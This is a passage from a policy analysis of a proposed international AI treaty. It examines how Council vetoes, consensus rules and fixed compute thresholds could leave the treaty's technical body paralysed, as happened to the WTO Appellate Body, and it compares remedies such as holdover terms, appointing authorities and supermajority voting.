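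The draft also gives each Council member a veto over inspections. If a government suspects that another is hiding a data centre, it can ask for a challenge inspection, but the Council must approve it by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory, much as a losing government under GATT could block the ruling against it. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it.

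The inspected government must also approve the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to work with governments to maintain lists of acceptable people. NAFTA's roster was meant to work the same way, but the three governments let it lapse. To make up for this weakness, the draft relies heavily on each side's own intelligence services. It also places American and Chinese inspectors at the sites of the larger permitted training runs.

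### How long a blocked body would last

The Appellate Body declined slowly enough for members to see it coming, and a simple formula gives a rough estimate of how long another body would last.

Suppose a body has n experts who serve terms of T months, and it needs a quorum of q to act. If the terms end at even intervals, one expert leaves every T/n months. The body stops working when q − 1 experts remain, which takes n − q + 1 departures. If a government starts to block every appointment and reappointment just after a new expert has joined, the body lasts

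(n − q + 1) × T / n months.

A body with seven seats, 48-month terms and a quorum of three loses its quorum at the fifth departure. With evenly staggered terms, that happens about 34 months (5 × 48 / 7) after a block on appointments begins. If the block starts just before a term ends, the first departure comes almost immediately and the body keeps its quorum for about 27 months.

The Appellate Body lost its quorum a little over 27 months after the United States first refused every selection, or just over 29 months after Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández's seat fell vacant. The match is close partly by luck. Two seats were already empty when the refusals began, which should have ended the quorum sooner, but the remaining judges' terms happened to end later than if they had been evenly spaced.

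Under the formula, adding seats also helps little. Fifteen experts with a quorum of five and the same terms would last about 35 months, only a month longer than seven experts with a quorum of three. Since (n − q + 1)/n is never greater than one, no combination of seats and quorum can make a blocked body last longer than a single term. Longer terms help more. If second terms were automatic, so that each expert served 96 months, the body of seven would last about 69 months.

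A body can fail much faster if its members' terms all end together. The 60 members of the EU's panel finish their terms around June 2028, and the UN's AI panel also has a single end date. If a government had a veto over appointments to either, it would need to use it only once to empty the panel. A single Director-General's post could also fall vacant on the first refusal if the term ended when relations between Washington and Beijing were bad, without the two years of warning that WTO members had.

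### What a frozen threshold would allow

While such a body is idle, training keeps getting more efficient, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year. Researchers measure this gain in efficiency with effective compute, the number of operations a training run would have needed to reach the same result with an earlier year's methods. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the same threshold allows g^t times as much effective compute as it did at the start.

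Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The Appellate Body has been without a quorum for almost seven years. If that trend continued and a threshold stayed frozen for seven years, the effective compute it allowed would grow by a factor of 3^7, or about 2,200. A training run at a limit of 10^24 FLOP would then be equivalent to one of 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP at the starting year's efficiency. That is about 550 times the training compute that the MIRI researchers estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in 2025.

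If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the increase would be 6^7, or about 280,000 times. Both rates are assumptions. The threefold rate extends an average of past progress into the future, and the sixfold rate doubles it to show how much the result depends on the rate. Past progress has been uneven. Ho and colleagues credit one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), with a 7.2-fold efficiency gain, or about two years of ordinary progress.

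The result would be much smaller if governments could slow the research, as the MIRI draft tries to do by banning work on better training methods. At 1.5-fold a year, seven years would bring a 17-fold increase. But a ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large training runs, and the technical body would be responsible for keeping the research ban's rules up to date.

Lowering the threshold may not be enough even if nobody blocks it. To offset seven years of threefold annual progress, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 4.6 × 10^20. By the MIRI researchers' figures, 16 Nvidia H100 chips could do that much training in under eight hours, and their draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. The technical body would also have to tighten the rules on chips, and the same two governments would have to consent to that.

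A frozen threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will train models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and some of those models will no longer be unusual. The AI Act lets the Commissionּ also designate a model below the threshold if the panel warns about it. A treaty that banned everything above a fixed threshold would instead need a way to make exceptions. The MIRI draft would let the technical body exempt safe uses such as medical technology, again subject to either government's veto.

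### Whether consensus protects strict limits

Scher and colleagues have a good reason for requiring consensus. They describe their agreement as "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds" because every Council member must agree before it can be weakened. If American companies persuaded Washington to seek a ban threshold of 10^26 FLOP, China could refuse, and the threshold would stay at 10^24. Under majority voting in a larger council, a coalition of governments with AI industries might raise it.

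The argument works for a written limit because the limit has no end date, but a Director-General's term does end. A government that wanted more room for its developers could leave Article IV alone and refuse to agree to a successor. The protection against amendment would survive, as it did at the WTO, and the ban would still be 10^24 FLOP on paper, but there would be nobody to propose a lower limit or order an emergency change.

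Even for the written limit, a consensus rule does more to keep the number unchanged than to keep it serving its purpose. The limit has to fall as training becomes more efficient, but a single government can veto every reduction. The Director-General's emergency power delays this problem by only 30 days.

Drafters could keep the advantage by making the threshold harder to raise than to lower. Raising it could require consensus, while a reduction proposed by the technical body could take effect unless every Council member rejected it. A more predictable version would write a schedule into the treaty, with the threshold falling by a fixed factor each year unless the parties agreed to change it. The threshold would then keep falling even if one government objected to every change. However, the parties would have to guess the rate of progress in advance. If they guessed too high, the ban would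 reach harmless research, and any one government could block a correction.

### How an AI treaty would differ from the WTO

An AI treaty might need far fewer governments to agree. Suppose each member of an organisation has an independent 1% chance of objecting to an appointment. The chance that nobody objects is about 19% with 166 members and 98% with two. But the WTO filled the Appellate Body for two decades even with its much larger membership, and the later refusals that emptied it came from one government, the United States. The United States would also sit on the MIRI draft's Council, so cutting the membership from 166 to two would not remove that objector.

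In a council of two, however, the other member could retaliate against an objector. If the United States blocked a Director-General, China could refuse the budget or withhold its approval from American training runs. The other WTO members could not retaliate in this way because they wanted the Appellate Body to work, and obstructing it further would not have punished the United States. The threat of retaliation might keep both governments cooperating, but it could also halt the whole agreement after one quarrel.

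Governments may also care less about technical advice than about binding judgments. This point holds for the EU and UN panels, whose reports bind no government. But the technical body in the MIRI draft can refuse or pause a training run, and its method for counting operations can determine whether a developer has broken the ban.

Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model and another 5 × 10^23 to have an older model write its training data. The company is well under the limit if only the training counts, but if the technical body decides that producing the data counts too, the total is 1.1 × 10^24 and the company has broken the treaty. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which most naturally excludes writing the data. The company's government could therefore reasonably complain, as the United States did about zeroing, that experts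 had invented an obligation it never accepted. The experts might also reasonably reply that the limit would achieve little if developers could move half the computation outside it.

At the WTO, the United States could not reverse Appellate Body rulings it opposed, so it blocked appointments instead. Under the MIRI draft, a Council member could veto the technical body's decision. This removes much of the motive for blocking appointments, and it is the best reason to think that the Appellate Body's fate is a poor guide to this draft. But a government could use the veto to overturn a correct finding against one of its own companies as well as a mistaken one.

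Paralysis also has different effects in the two systems. At the WTO, a government that loses a case can appeal into the void and keep its illegal duties, so paralysis rewards the government that caused it. Under the MIRI draft, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors to start a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and anyone moving AI chips needs the technical body's permission. Paralysis would therefore obstruct developers in the blocking country too, and their complaints would give its government a reason to fill the post. This would do little to restrain a government that planned to train in secret.

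The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI treaty without vetoes might never exist, because the United States and China might refuse to sign it even if it were better designed. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Scher and colleagues give the two countries control of the Council because the agreement would be useless without them.

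This is a strong argument for some vetoes, but it does not show that each power needs a veto over whether an office is filled at all. The United States accepted WTO panels it could not block, so an AI treaty might also keep some vetoes and drop others.

### Remedies and their costs

Drafters have several ways to keep one objection from emptying a technical body. Some of them do nothing on a council of two.

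| Remedy | What happens if one party objects | On a council of two | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts stay until replaced | The sitting expert carries on | Works | A party that likes the sitting expert can refuse every successor |
| Appointing authority | An outsider fills the seat after a deadline | Works | Governments fight over who the outsider is |
| Negative consensus on a slate | The proposed experts take office | Works, since both must object to stop it | Whoever draws up the slate gains most of the power |
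| Supermajority vote | The others can outvote the objector | Useless, since two thirds of two means both | A great power may refuse to join |
| Separate way to overrule the experts | The experts stay, and governments reject a particular decision | Works if one party can use it | If it is too easy, the measurements follow politics |

The simplest change is to let experts stay in office until their successors arrive. The statute of the International Court of Justice does this for its judges, and one added sentence in the MIRI draft could do the same for the Director-General. If the treaty itself contained the rule, nobody could object, as the United States did to Rule 15, that the experts had extended their own terms. But the rule would not help when someone dies or resigns. It also suits AI less well than trade law, because an expert's knowledge of training methods can be out of date in a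 few years. Limiting the extra time to a year or two would reduce this problem, but the treaty would then need another way to fill the seat.

An appointing authority could provide that. The method works for WTO panelists under Article 8.7, but the choice of authority would be more sensitive for an AI treaty. The UN Secretary-General is an obvious candidate, but the United States has already called his selection of the UN's AI panel opaque. The treaty would also have to explicitly allow the authority to act when a party refuses to take part, because the ICJ's 1950 opinion on the peace treaties suggests that it otherwise could not.

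The treaty could still let each great power keep out people it distrusts. For example, the authority might publish nine names, let the United States and China each strike out up to three, and choose from the rest. At least three candidates would remain, so each government could influence who held the post but could not keep it empty. Both governments might still find all nine unacceptable, so much would depend on who drew up the list.

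A slate of nominees that passes unless every party rejects it raises the same question. If an independent committee drew up the slate, no party could simply seat its own nominee. But someone would have to appoint the committee, and governments would have to accept or reject its nominees as a group, as Ukraine found with the UN's AI panel.

Supermajority voting has the best record against a determined great power, since the OPCW's members used it to set up their investigation over Russia's objection. Supermajority voting would need a larger Council. With five members and a four-fifths rule, four could outvote the United States or China, so neither would be likely to agree. The MIRI draft allows the Council to grow, but its first two members would presumably have to approve each addition and could refuse any that might leave them outvoted.

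The United States complained that a bad Appellate Body ruling was almost impossible to correct. Letting governments overrule the experts would address that complaint most directly, but it is hard to decide how difficult overruling them should be. WTO members have never used their power to adopt authoritative interpretations, while the MIRI draft lets either government permanently cancel any technical decision. A middle course would let one government suspend a decision for six months, then require at least one other member's support to extend the suspension. On a council of two, this would give the other great power the final word, so the treaty might have to refer the question to outside experts instead. The problem is easier for the EU because Parliament or the Council can reject one change to the threshold without affecting the panel that advised on it.

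None of these remedies covers funding, so a treaty would also need a clause that continued the old budget until the parties agreed on a new one. Even then, a government could withhold its contribution. The MIRI draft is especially vulnerable to this because only Council members pay, which at first would leave the technical body with just two funders.

An appointment rule also could not keep a government from leaving. Miotti's draft allows withdrawal after six months' notice. The MIRI draft requires 12 months, and the departing country must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. These terms are meant to be a strong deterrent to withdrawal. But because a government would lose no chips by refusing to appoint a Director-General, they also make it more likely that a dissatisfied government would stay and use its vetoes from inside, as the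 United States has done at the WTO.
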